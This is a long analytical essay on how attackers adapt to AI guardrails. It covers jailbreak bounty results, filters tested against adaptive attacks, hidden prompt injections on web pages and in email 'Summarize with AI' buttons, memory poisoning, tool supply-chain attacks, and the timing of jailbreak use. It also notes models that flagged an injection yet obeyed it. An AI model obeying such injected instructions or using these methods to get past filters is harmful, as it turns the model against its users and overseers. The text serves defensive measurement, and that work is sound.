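The fall from 13 to 2 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by luck about one time in five. The three later versions together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That makes a real improvement much more likely, although Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the first two systems guarded different models.

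Finding a jailbreak also took longer. On the system with separate classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. They found one on the system that read prompts and answers together, which took 100 hours. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the final version in more than 1,700 hours.

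The single classifier increased the cost of the safeguards by about 50%, so Anthropic added a cheap first check for all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal calculations. It adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic closed some of the gaps that testers had found and also reduced false alarms.

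These testers had instructions, time and a financial reward for getting past the guardrail, so their results don't measure how many ordinary users would keep trying after a refusal.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Both kinds of attack on the first-generation classifiers can make the model worse at the attacker's task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on a difficult multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers.

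The lower score is close to guessing, so an attacker who used that jailbreak would get past the guardrail but receive mostly unreliable answers. The other attack left the model with about half its advantage over guessing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that lower the score less.

More capable models seem to lose less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic models using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and better models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't.

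The loss reduces *V*, what a successful attempt earns, in the earlier formula for when an attacker should switch methods. Switching became worthwhile after 200 attempts in that example. If *V* falls in proportion to the model's score, a 33.1% loss raises that number to about 360, and a 7.7% loss raises it to about 220. Even after a large percentage loss, an attacker may be better off than with a weaker model that isn't jailbroken. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 under the jailbreaks scored higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without them.

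Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers, so attackers can't simply choose the one that reduces the model's ability least. But the attack that got past the classifiers most reliably also caused one of the smallest losses of ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance on harder work. The models' performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly needed knowledge. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. That test used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Nobody has shown that losses on harmless science questions match losses on harmful ones.

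### A ranking that went out of date

A new guardrail can change which attack works best even if attackers invent nothing new. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows this with a fixed library of 30 published jailbreaks. The researchers ranked the jailbreaks by how often each had worked on 50 harmful requests, then tried them in that order on new requests to GPT-5.2, stopping after a success or five failures.

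Without an added guardrail, at least one of the five attempts worked on 77% of requests. With Llama Guard added, the figure fell to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most successful.

The old ranking measured how well each attack fooled the model. Once Llama Guard was in place, an attack also had to get past the filter. Suppose one jailbreak fools the model 80% of the time but gets past the filter only 5% of the time, while another fools the model 50% of the time and gets past the filter 40% of the time. If fooling the model and getting past the filter are independent, the first jailbreak succeeds 4% of the time and the second 20%. The second now succeeds five times as often as the first, even though it was the weaker attack without the filter.

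Part of the fall from 77% to 19% came from using the wrong order. The researchers tried to correct the ranking with results from earlier requests, with an LLM's judgement of which attacks suited each request, and with both:

| How they chose the order | Success without a guardrail | Success with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Old ranking updated with results | 77.6% | 25.4% |
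| LLM's choice, using the old ranking | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| LLM's choice updated with results | 79.8% | 34.6% |

The best method recovered about 16 of the 58 percentage points lost in attack success. Most of the remaining drop probably came from Llama Guard blocking attacks that would have failed in any order, although a better order might have recovered a little more. A developer who tested only the attacks favoured before the guardrail was added would conclude that it let 19% of requests through, when attacks from the same library could get at least 34.6% through.

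The ranking here used success rates, not how often people had tried each attack. A ranking by frequency could go wrong in the same way if attackers choose what works. The experiment also understates what a human attacker could do, because the attack library was fixed, so nobody could rewrite an attack to get past Llama Guard.

### Filters tested before and after attackers adapt

Tests with fixed attacks can make filters look very effective. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of jailbreak against seven models and six filters. Nearly every kind was detectable by at least one filter. The paper concludes that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks by testing models without the filters that companies usually add.

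It is easy for at least one filter to detect an attack if false alarms don't count. One of the filters with the highest detection rates also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test. Llama Guard was more useful, catching 96% of undisguised harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 6% of harmless ones on similar subjects. But when Xin and colleagues ran disguised attacks against one small model, between 0% and 26% got past Llama Guard, depending on the method.

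Researchers designed most of these attacks to fool a model rather than a filter, so the results have the same weakness as Hotmail's tests on stored mail. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study, found that attackers who tailored their methods to a defence could get past most of the published defences it tested.

Xin and colleagues ran a small test in which the attacker could adapt. One LLM wrote a jailbreak, then rewrote it based on how well it had worked. At first, the rewriting stopped as soon as the target model gave a harmful answer, and only 28.4% of the attacks also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. When the rewriting continued until the answer passed the filter too, 88.3% of the attacks succeeded. With no filter, 97.6% succeeded.

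The filter therefore stopped few attacks by a program that could test against it, but each success took more rounds of writing. The program needed about 2.1 rounds per success without the filter, and the adapted version needed about 3.9 with it. The test used one filter and a small, weakly protected model, so the numbers could be very different for a leading commercial system.

Nearly doubling the attacker's work matters little if each round costs a fraction of a cent, unless a developer notices repeated blocked requests and suspends the account.

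## Whether attackers move to images, retrieved pages, tools and other models

If attackers can't get a request past a text filter by rewording it, they can look for a channel the filter doesn't check. Best-reply planning predicts that many will, and companies have reported more attacks through several newer channels. But attacks through a channel can increase without any attackers having moved there from another one.

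Suppose a company starts filtering typed text in March, and by June it finds twice as many attacks in the emails its agent reads. The filter may have pushed attackers out of the text box. Email may have become more worthwhile to attack because more customers now let the agent read their inboxes. Or the company's staff may only have started checking email more carefully. Each explanation predicts something different:

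| Why recorded attacks rose | Attacks through the old channel | People using the new channel | The same search on older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail displaced attackers | Fall after the guardrail | Many whose attacks it had blocked | Finds few attacks before the guardrail |
| The channel became worth attacking | Need not change | Mostly newcomers | Finds few attacks before agents used the channel |
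| Defenders began to look | Need not change | The same people as before | Finds about as many attacks as now |

The best evidence would come from following blocked attackers to see what they do next. If that isn't possible, the company could compare its service with a similar one that added no text filter. If email attacks doubled on both, the filter probably wasn't the cause. An increase can also have more than one cause, since a filter won't push many attackers into a channel where they have nothing to gain.

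### Images and audio

A chatbot that accepts pictures or speech may follow requests written in an image or spoken aloud. A filter that checks only typed text misses these requests unless other software first transcribes them. Spammers exploited the same gap by putting their advertisements in images.

Changing the channel helps an attacker less when a guardrail checks the model's answer, because instructions for making a weapon are just as harmful whether the request was typed, photographed or spoken. Checking the answer is less effective when a picture contains a hidden instruction for an agent, because the resulting action, such as sending a file to a colleague, may look ordinary.

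Public counts of prompt injection can't show whether attackers have moved to images. The main counts come from searches of web pages for written phrases, which would have missed words inside a picture.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. When they reviewed the matches, more than half were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or article about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

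Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections. The researchers sorted the combined collection by aim, and some injections had more than one:

| Aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
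| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the web archive, while people posting comments and other messages wrote less than 2%. Most of the operators seem to have wanted to stop AI systems from copying their pages, so they are unlikely to be jailbreakers who switched to injections after a text filter blocked them. If anything pushed them towards prompt injection, it was probably AI crawlers that ignored robots.txt, the file where a site lists what automated visitors may read.

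The injections were mostly crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and nearly all were instructions for the model to drop its task and do something else. The most common template was a request for random numbers. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, often because the operator had put them in parts of the server's response that a browser doesn't display.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages. Of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection, so many of these injections were online well before the 2026 reports about them. At least 5,672 of the pages had an injection in October 2024, so the total grew by at most 71% over the year. The true growth was probably lower, because sites also remove injections. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they checked were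 gone or no longer appeared.

Google found that a narrower group, the injections it classed as malicious, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It ran the same search on several versions of the archive, so closer attention by Google can't explain the rise. But Google didn't publish the number of malicious injections, so the increase could be only a few pages.

Google's explanation is that agents are more valuable to attack now that they can do more, and that automation has made attacks cheaper. It didn't report a matching fall in typed attacks, which would have suggested that attackers were switching channels. It also found few attempts to use the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

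Later reports describe attackers with more to gain. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This kind of theft is possible only if an agent can make payments, so these attackers were probably responding to what agents can now do.

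More companies were also looking for indirect prompt injection by then. Google and the security company Forcepoint published their findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Zscaler could run its search on older copies of the web, as Google did, to check whether attacks increased or companies were just searching more.

### The same instruction in four forms

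Whether an injection works depends partly on how an agent's software prepares the page for the model. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages with different injections and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four forms:

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
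| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes signs that somebody hid the instruction, such as code that makes the text tiny or invisible. The other three forms keep some of these signs. Many HTML pages and server responses were too long for the smaller models, so injections succeeded less often for a reason unrelated to safety. But the snapshots rarely caused failures, and injections in them still succeeded much less often than in plain text, so page length doesn't explain the whole difference.

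Small models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. Proprietary commercial models followed 0.6% across all four forms and pointed out the injection in 25% of runs. In six runs, models warned about an injection but obeyed it anyway.

These rates are low partly because most of the injections were crude. The models also only had to write a summary and couldn't send email or spend money. An attacker who tailors an injection to one company's agent could succeed much more often, especially if the injection reads like ordinary office correspondence.

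### Email and stored memory

Researchers can't search private inboxes the way they search the public web, so evidence about email has to come from companies that process it. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to change what an assistant remembers. The prompts came from 31 real businesses rather than from hackers or scammers.

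The prompts were mostly behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. The prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, so a guardrail that only separates the user's instructions from outside content may let it through.

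Businesses already try to influence search engines, and AI assistants give them a new way to reach the same customers. Free tools for adding the buttons made the technique easy to copy. These companies seem to be newcomers taking up a channel that had become worthwhile, since Microsoft didn't describe any guardrail that had blocked them elsewhere. A single 60-day count can't establish Microsoft's claim that the technique is a growing trend. The count also includes all attempts, whether or not they changed an assistant's answers.

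Microsoft protects its Copilot assistant by filtering known injection patterns, separating outside content from the user's instructions, and letting users see and delete what the assistant has stored. The company reports that some memory attacks people found earlier no longer work.

Memory is harder to guard when an attack happens in stages. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a shared document contains a hidden instruction to send out the user's schedule. The assistant does nothing unusual when it reads the document, but days later a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instruction, and the assistant changes its memory. A guardrail that checks only what the assistant does right after opening the document would miss the attack.

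Researchers have shown that attacks on an AI agent's memory can work. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days in July 2026, one by poisoning an agent's memory. Such demonstrations help developers find open channels, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

### Tools and connected software

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) comes closest to describing a move from a guarded channel to an unguarded one. It reports that attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough in getting past the core security of leading models. Instead, they attacked the software around the models, including the add-ons and connectors that let agents do useful work.

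In February, researchers reported malicious packages disguised as skills, or add-ons, for OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its user's computer. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP said it had tampered with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from several AI companies. The group used its access to steal passwords and keys for cloud services, then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from them.

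TeamPCP's other targets suggest that this wasn't displacement. They included Trivy, a conventional security tool that scans software for flaws. A group that steals passwords by tampering with popular software would have reason to attack LiteLLM even if every model were easy to jailbreak. Evidence that TeamPCP had first tried and failed to attack the models directly would make displacement more likely.

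OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill for malicious code, then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. The scan protects users against malicious skills, but it doesn't check what a harmless skill retrieves later, such as a web page with a hidden instruction. Gavish describes injection through data and tools as a problem that developers can't solve permanently.

### Fine-tuning and open-weight models

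Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. An attacker can use this to weaken the model's trained refusals, which may be easier than finding a prompt that gets past them. Natanzi and Tang recommend that companies restrict fine-tuning services and retest a model's safety after each change. Companies can also screen the training examples, although attackers can disguise them, as the earlier test of Llama Guard showed. Separate filters on requests and answers can still work after fine-tuning if the company applies them to the customer's version.

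Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer without those filters, and train away its refusals. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to ban.

Investigators sometimes learn by accident what a user did after a model refused to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

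The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, but the refusal may not have pushed the user to another model, since people could have planned it themselves. The user's reports also said, though OpenAI couldn't confirm it, that teams were experimenting with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as part of a wider effort. They may therefore have been using these models before the refusal.

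Few people saw the posts that OpenAI found. The campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and its most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The campaign continued despite the refusal, but those removals may have limited the harm.

### Banned users and other companies

A user whose account is closed can also try another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes several groups that kept working after it banned them, and they took different paths:

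- **A2Z:** OpenAI disrupted this influence operation in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people.
- **Stop News:** This Russian operation returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. It generated far fewer images there than before and used other companies' tools to make videos.
- **Nine—emdash Line:** Part of this network, which probably originated in China, kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

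A2Z is the best evidence of operators moving from one company's models to another's, but they may have been using both all along. Stop News was at most partly displaced, because it came back to the company that had banned it. The third network may have switched models, or people may have written its later posts.

Attackers also use several models for convenience. One group that was using ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI hadn't yet banned the group, so its interest in DeepSeek wasn't a response to a ban.

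None of these cases shows what share of banned users move. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, but it can report a move only when investigators recognise the same people again. Anthropic studied a much larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but one person may have opened several of them.

Some attackers prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one group using software that combines accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. When one account stops working, the group can send its next request through another. A second group tried to use a program that opens paid accounts automatically. Such tools nearly eliminate the one-time cost of switching, which is *K* in the earlier formula for when moving is worthwhile.

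Other attackers use AI access that somebody else pays for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the criminals' own accounts wouldn't have stopped this, and cancelling the stolen key could have interrupted the victim's business.

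The same report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the cyber attacks it describes used Claude Fable or Mythos, which have strong safeguards against hacking. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They may have avoided the better guarded models, but they couldn't have used Fable 5 for most of the period because it came out only in June 2026. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers pick each model. A better test would be to count how many users whose requests Fable blocked then sent similar requests to Opus.

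### When one company's success affects another

Moves between companies can make a guardrail look more useful than it is. Suppose 1,000 attackers a month each make one attempt on company A's model, and 20% succeed. A new guardrail cuts the success rate to 2%. Of the attackers, 400 stay with A and 600 move to company B. The effect on the total depends on how well B's model is guarded:

| Success rate at B | Successes at A | Added successes at B | Total, compared with 200 before |
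|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| 32% | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| 50% | 8 | 300 | 308 |

In all three cases, company A records a drop from 200 successful attacks to 8, and company B receives 600 extra attacks. Neither company can tell from its own count of attempts whether the guardrail reduced the total, left it unchanged or raised it.

The damage from each success matters too. If B's model is less capable, a successful attacker may get less useful help from it. At a 50% success rate, if each success at B does half as much harm as one at A, the total harm equals that of 158 successes at A, which is less than before.

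Attackers who had compared both models probably chose A because it worked better for them, so moving to B should leave them worse off. Total harm is more likely to rise if many attackers had never tried B and discover that it is easier to attack. It can also rise if attacks through B hurt victims more, even if the attackers earn no more than before.

Companies could learn more by sharing records of the groups they ban. OpenAI could connect A2Z to the later operation only because Anthropic had published its findings. If every major company shared these records, investigators could see how many banned groups reappeared elsewhere and how soon, though they would still miss groups that had switched to running open-weight models on their own computers.

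## What records of past attacks can and cannot predict

Even if AI companies shared all their records, the records would cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Anyone who ranks threats by frequency assumes that future attacks will resemble recorded ones. That assumption can fail if detectors catch some kinds of attack far more often than others, if attackers are saving their best attacks for later, or if the guardrails have changed since the attacks were recorded.

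### Attacks missing from the log

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 text attacks and 200 image attacks in a month. Its developer designed the detectors for text, so they catch 90% of the text attacks but only 5% of the image attacks:

| Channel | Attacks | Records | Share of records | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 | 900 | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Images | 200 | 10 | 1.1% | 16.7% |

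The detectors miss 190 image attacks and only 100 text attacks. If every missed attack does the same damage, nearly two-thirds of the damage comes from images, which make up about 1% of the records. A team that ranked channels by this log would put images near the bottom. The 2007 figures for image spam also conflicted partly because companies differed in what they could see.

The team can correct the log by planting test attacks in each channel and counting how many the detectors catch. If a channel has *n* records and the detectors catch a share *r* of the planted attacks, the team estimates *n*/*r* real attacks. That gives 900/0.9 = 1,000 for text and 10/0.05 = 200 for images, which restores the true shares.

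Dividing by a small detection rate magnifies errors. If staff plant 100 image attacks and the detectors catch five, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The ten records could then represent about 90 to 460 attacks, or 8% to 32% of the total. The division also magnifies the effect of false alarms. If three of the ten records turn out to be harmless pictures, the estimate falls from 200 attacks to 140.

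According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), people who test AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases, and they choose the cases and decide when to stop as they go. With 20 planted image attacks and a 5% detection rate, there is a 36% chance that the detectors catch none. The measured rate would then be zero, and staff could not divide by it. Ordinary margins of error also depend on staff fixing the tests in advance. The paper proposes statistical tests that limit false conclusions even when the auditor picks each case after seeing earlier results.

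The planted attacks also have to resemble real ones. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who copy a model by sending it many prompts and training a smaller model on the answers. They can spread the prompts over many accounts so that each account looks ordinary. Khilar planted campaigns of 50 accounts in 24 weeks of real chat logs and ran a detector on each week. Although all the prompts came through the same channel, the detector caught the campaign in 93% of weeks when the accounts sent maths problems, 62% when they sent coding problems and 1% when they sent a broad mix of instructions. A company that planted only maths campaigns would think it caught nearly all attacks and would hardly correct its log for the ones it missed.

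Staff don't send test attacks through a channel that nobody has listed, so the team has no detection rate for it, and zero records could mean zero attacks or thousands. Reviewing a random sample of all traffic helps a little, but the company can sample only traffic that it stores. And if 200 attacks are hidden among a million requests, a sample of 10,000 will contain about two. Complaints about the results of an attack, such as a payment the user never approved, may reveal an unlisted channel sooner.

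Reports from outside researchers also have gaps. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign agreements not to publish without consent. Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks on Fable 5 has no such agreement. Public records could therefore contain more hacking jailbreaks than biological ones even if researchers found equal numbers of both. Many jailbreakers skip these programmes and post on X, so the public record also over-represents people who want attention.

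### Attacks that nobody has used yet

An attacker with a working jailbreak may choose not to use it yet. Using it gives the developer a chance to notice and block it, and next year's AI model may be more useful to a criminal than this year's. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice.

Suppose the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. It may stop working because the developer improves its classifiers, because someone else reports it, or because it fails on newer models. Suppose also that a working jailbreak is worth 1 unit today and gains one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes *t* months. An attacker who waits *w* months can then expect

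*U*(*w*) = 2<sup>−*w*/*h*</sup>(1 + *w*/*t*)

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to *w*:

*U*′(*w*) = 2<sup>−*w*/*h*</sup> [1/*t* − (ln 2/*h*)(1 + *w*/*t*)]

Inside the square brackets, 1/*t* is the value that a working jailbreak gains in another month. The other term is the value the attacker risks losing in that month, and it grows as the jailbreak becomes more valuable. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when 1 + *w*/*t* = *h*/(*t* ln 2). The best delay is therefore

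*w*\* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

For *t*, the essay takes 4.3 months from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete. An earlier METR dataset gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) notes. The results for both are:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay if *t* = 4.3 months | Best delay if *t* = 7 months |
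|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 10.3 months |
| 60 months | 82.3 months | 79.6 months |

The last row uses about five years, an estimate the essay cites for how long secret software flaws typically survive. If jailbreaks lasted that long, we could learn little from today's records about the best attacks people already have. But the value of *t* is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the length of task a model can complete may not correspond to how much a criminal can earn by using it.

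The reward for waiting can also be small. With a six-month half-life and *t* = 4.3, a jailbreak has about a 60% chance of still working after the best delay, and if it does, it is worth about twice as much. The expected gain over using it at once is only 22%, and the attacker has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. An attacker who needs money now, or dislikes risk, would probably not wait.

The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead. The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but names no case. Most criminals may not plan this way. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers update their tools slowly and pick easy options, which suggests that they keep using their existing tools for as long as those are profitable.

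Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, help explain which attackers would wait to use an attack. Their model distinguishes an attack's chance of surviving a year if used from its chance if unused. In one example, a die roll sets how much is at stake each year, money loses 10% of its value a year, and using the attack halves its chance of survival. The owner should use the attack on any roll if it has only a 10% chance of surviving a year unused, but should wait for a four or higher if it is certain to survive unused.

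Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an attacker whose stakes never change, such as a thief who sells stolen card details, should use an attack immediately and for as long as possible. Governments have more reason to wait, because a war or crisis can make one year matter far more than the rest. Attackers have less reason to wait if they can use a jailbreak quietly with little risk of losing it. The essay's model leaves this out because its attacker chooses a single time to use the jailbreak.

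The essay's assumption about growth matters even more. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of gaining one unit, the expected value would be 2<sup>*w*(1/*t* − 1/*h*)</sup>. An attacker would then always gain by waiting longer if the jailbreak's half-life were more than 4.3 months, and would lose by waiting if it were less. If the value instead stopped growing after two months, nobody would gain by waiting longer than that. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes.

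More than one attacker may also know the same jailbreak. Suppose it has a half-life of six months, and a rival who has found it has a 50% chance of using it and getting it blocked in that time. If the two risks are independent, the half-life falls to three months, and the best delay before using the jailbreak falls from 4.4 months to about a day.

When jailbreaks are easy to find, rival attackers are likely to have them too. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with an automated toolkit and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 the cost was $58, and some of the ingredients came from public forums. An attacker has little reason to save a jailbreak that anyone can replace for $58. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding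 one this way would cost over $14,000. It is more plausible that attackers would withhold jailbreaks for models like these, because jailbreaks are scarce and rivals are less likely to have the same one.

Some jailbreaks keep working from one model to the next. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an old, publicly known bypass worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so the bypass will keep working on them. But those copies won't become more capable, so waiting helps an attacker only if the bypass also works on a later model.

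If attackers save jailbreaks, many of those jailbreaks will first appear soon after the release of a more capable model. Companies often release new guardrails at the same time, so a defender could easily mistake saved jailbreaks for new ones made in response to the guardrails.

### Measuring what a guardrail changes

Records from before a guardrail was added show how attackers behaved without it, which is why an old ranking of jailbreaks was a poor predictor once researchers added Llama Guard. A developer can learn more by measuring attacks before and after releasing the guardrail.

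Shares alone can mislead. Suppose a service receives 900 text attacks and 100 email attacks a month, and a new text guardrail cuts the text attacks to 300. Email's share rises from 10% to 25% even if the number of email attacks stays the same. The developer therefore needs totals for each channel, and preferably the same totals for a similar service without the guardrail:

| Monthly attacks | Text before | Text after | Email before | Email after |
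|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service with the new guardrail | 900 | 300 | 100 | 220 |
| Similar service without it | 900 | 900 | 100 | 160 |

Email attacks rose by 120 on the guarded service and by 60 on the other, so the guardrail probably caused about 60 of the extra attacks. That is a tenth of the 600 text attacks that disappeared. The remaining 540 may have stopped or gone to another company.

The developer also has to count successes. Suppose text attacks succeed 50% of the time without the guardrail and 10% with it, and email attacks succeed 60% of the time. The guarded service then has 162 successful attacks a month, compared with 546 on the other service, so the guardrail prevents about 384. Counting only attempts can miss an improvement. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* covers conversations in which only the assistants' answers became less toxic, and a count of attempts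 would have missed that change.

Companies often use an AI judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and it makes mistakes. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compared its automated judge with human reviewers and found that on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of the 85 successes the reviewers identified. If a judge misses a quarter of successes both before and after a guardrail's release, the measured percentage fall in successes will still be about right. But if attackers respond to the guardrail by having the model disguise its answers, the judge may miss a larger share afterwards, and the measured fall will overstate the guardrail's effect.

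The same problem affects counts of attempts. A new guardrail often detects attacks that the old one missed, so the number of recorded attacks can jump on the day of release even if attackers do nothing new. The developer can avoid this by running the new detector for a few weeks before letting it block anything, and by planting the same test attacks before and after the release.

A company can create a comparison group by releasing the guardrail to some customers first. Attackers can spoil the comparison by opening accounts in the unprotected group, which adds attacks there and makes the guardrail look more effective than it is. Releasing the guardrail by region may reduce this problem, though attackers can disguise their location.

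To find out whether blocked attackers move, the developer has to track what they do after the block. It could record what share of blocked accounts try again within a week, and whether they reword the attack or change channel. But one attacker can use many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had six testers attack a monitoring system for two months, and they used 1,159 user IDs. The testers often reused variants of an attack under different IDs, so grouping similar attacks can help a developer recognise the same person.

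The time until the first new method succeeds shows how long a guardrail holds, but only if the developer decides beforehand what counts as new. FAR.AI's technical report notes that hundreds of jailbreaks may be minor variants of one. If every rewording counts, the first new attack may appear within hours, but the first attack through a new channel may take months, so it makes sense to record both times. If nothing has appeared after 60 days, the developer knows only that nobody has detected a new method in that time.

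Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix. Outsiders could then compare companies' guardrails without relying on the companies' own accounts.

### Finding attacks unlike any on record

A detector trained on past attacks may miss a new kind. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) simulates this by removing every example of one type of jailbreak from a detector's training data and testing the detector on that type alone. A company can't train a detector on a type it hasn't recognised, so researchers have also looked for ways to notice new attacks without labelled examples.

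Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a detector for prompts that don't match any known jailbreak method. It compares a model's internal state as it processes each prompt with stored examples of every known method. For each method, it calculates roughly what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new prompt. The detector raises an alarm when even the best-matching method fits the last ten prompts badly on three checks in a row.

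The researchers tested the detector with eleven jailbreak methods, hiding one at a time. It detected 46% of switches to a hidden method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method. New methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect.

Qian and colleagues' test streams contained only attacks. In real traffic, another filter would first have to separate attacks from ordinary requests, and if it were trained on known attacks, it might discard new ones. Piet and colleagues' check, which tries other harmful requests in a suspicious prompt, avoids this problem but finds only jailbreaks that have already worked.

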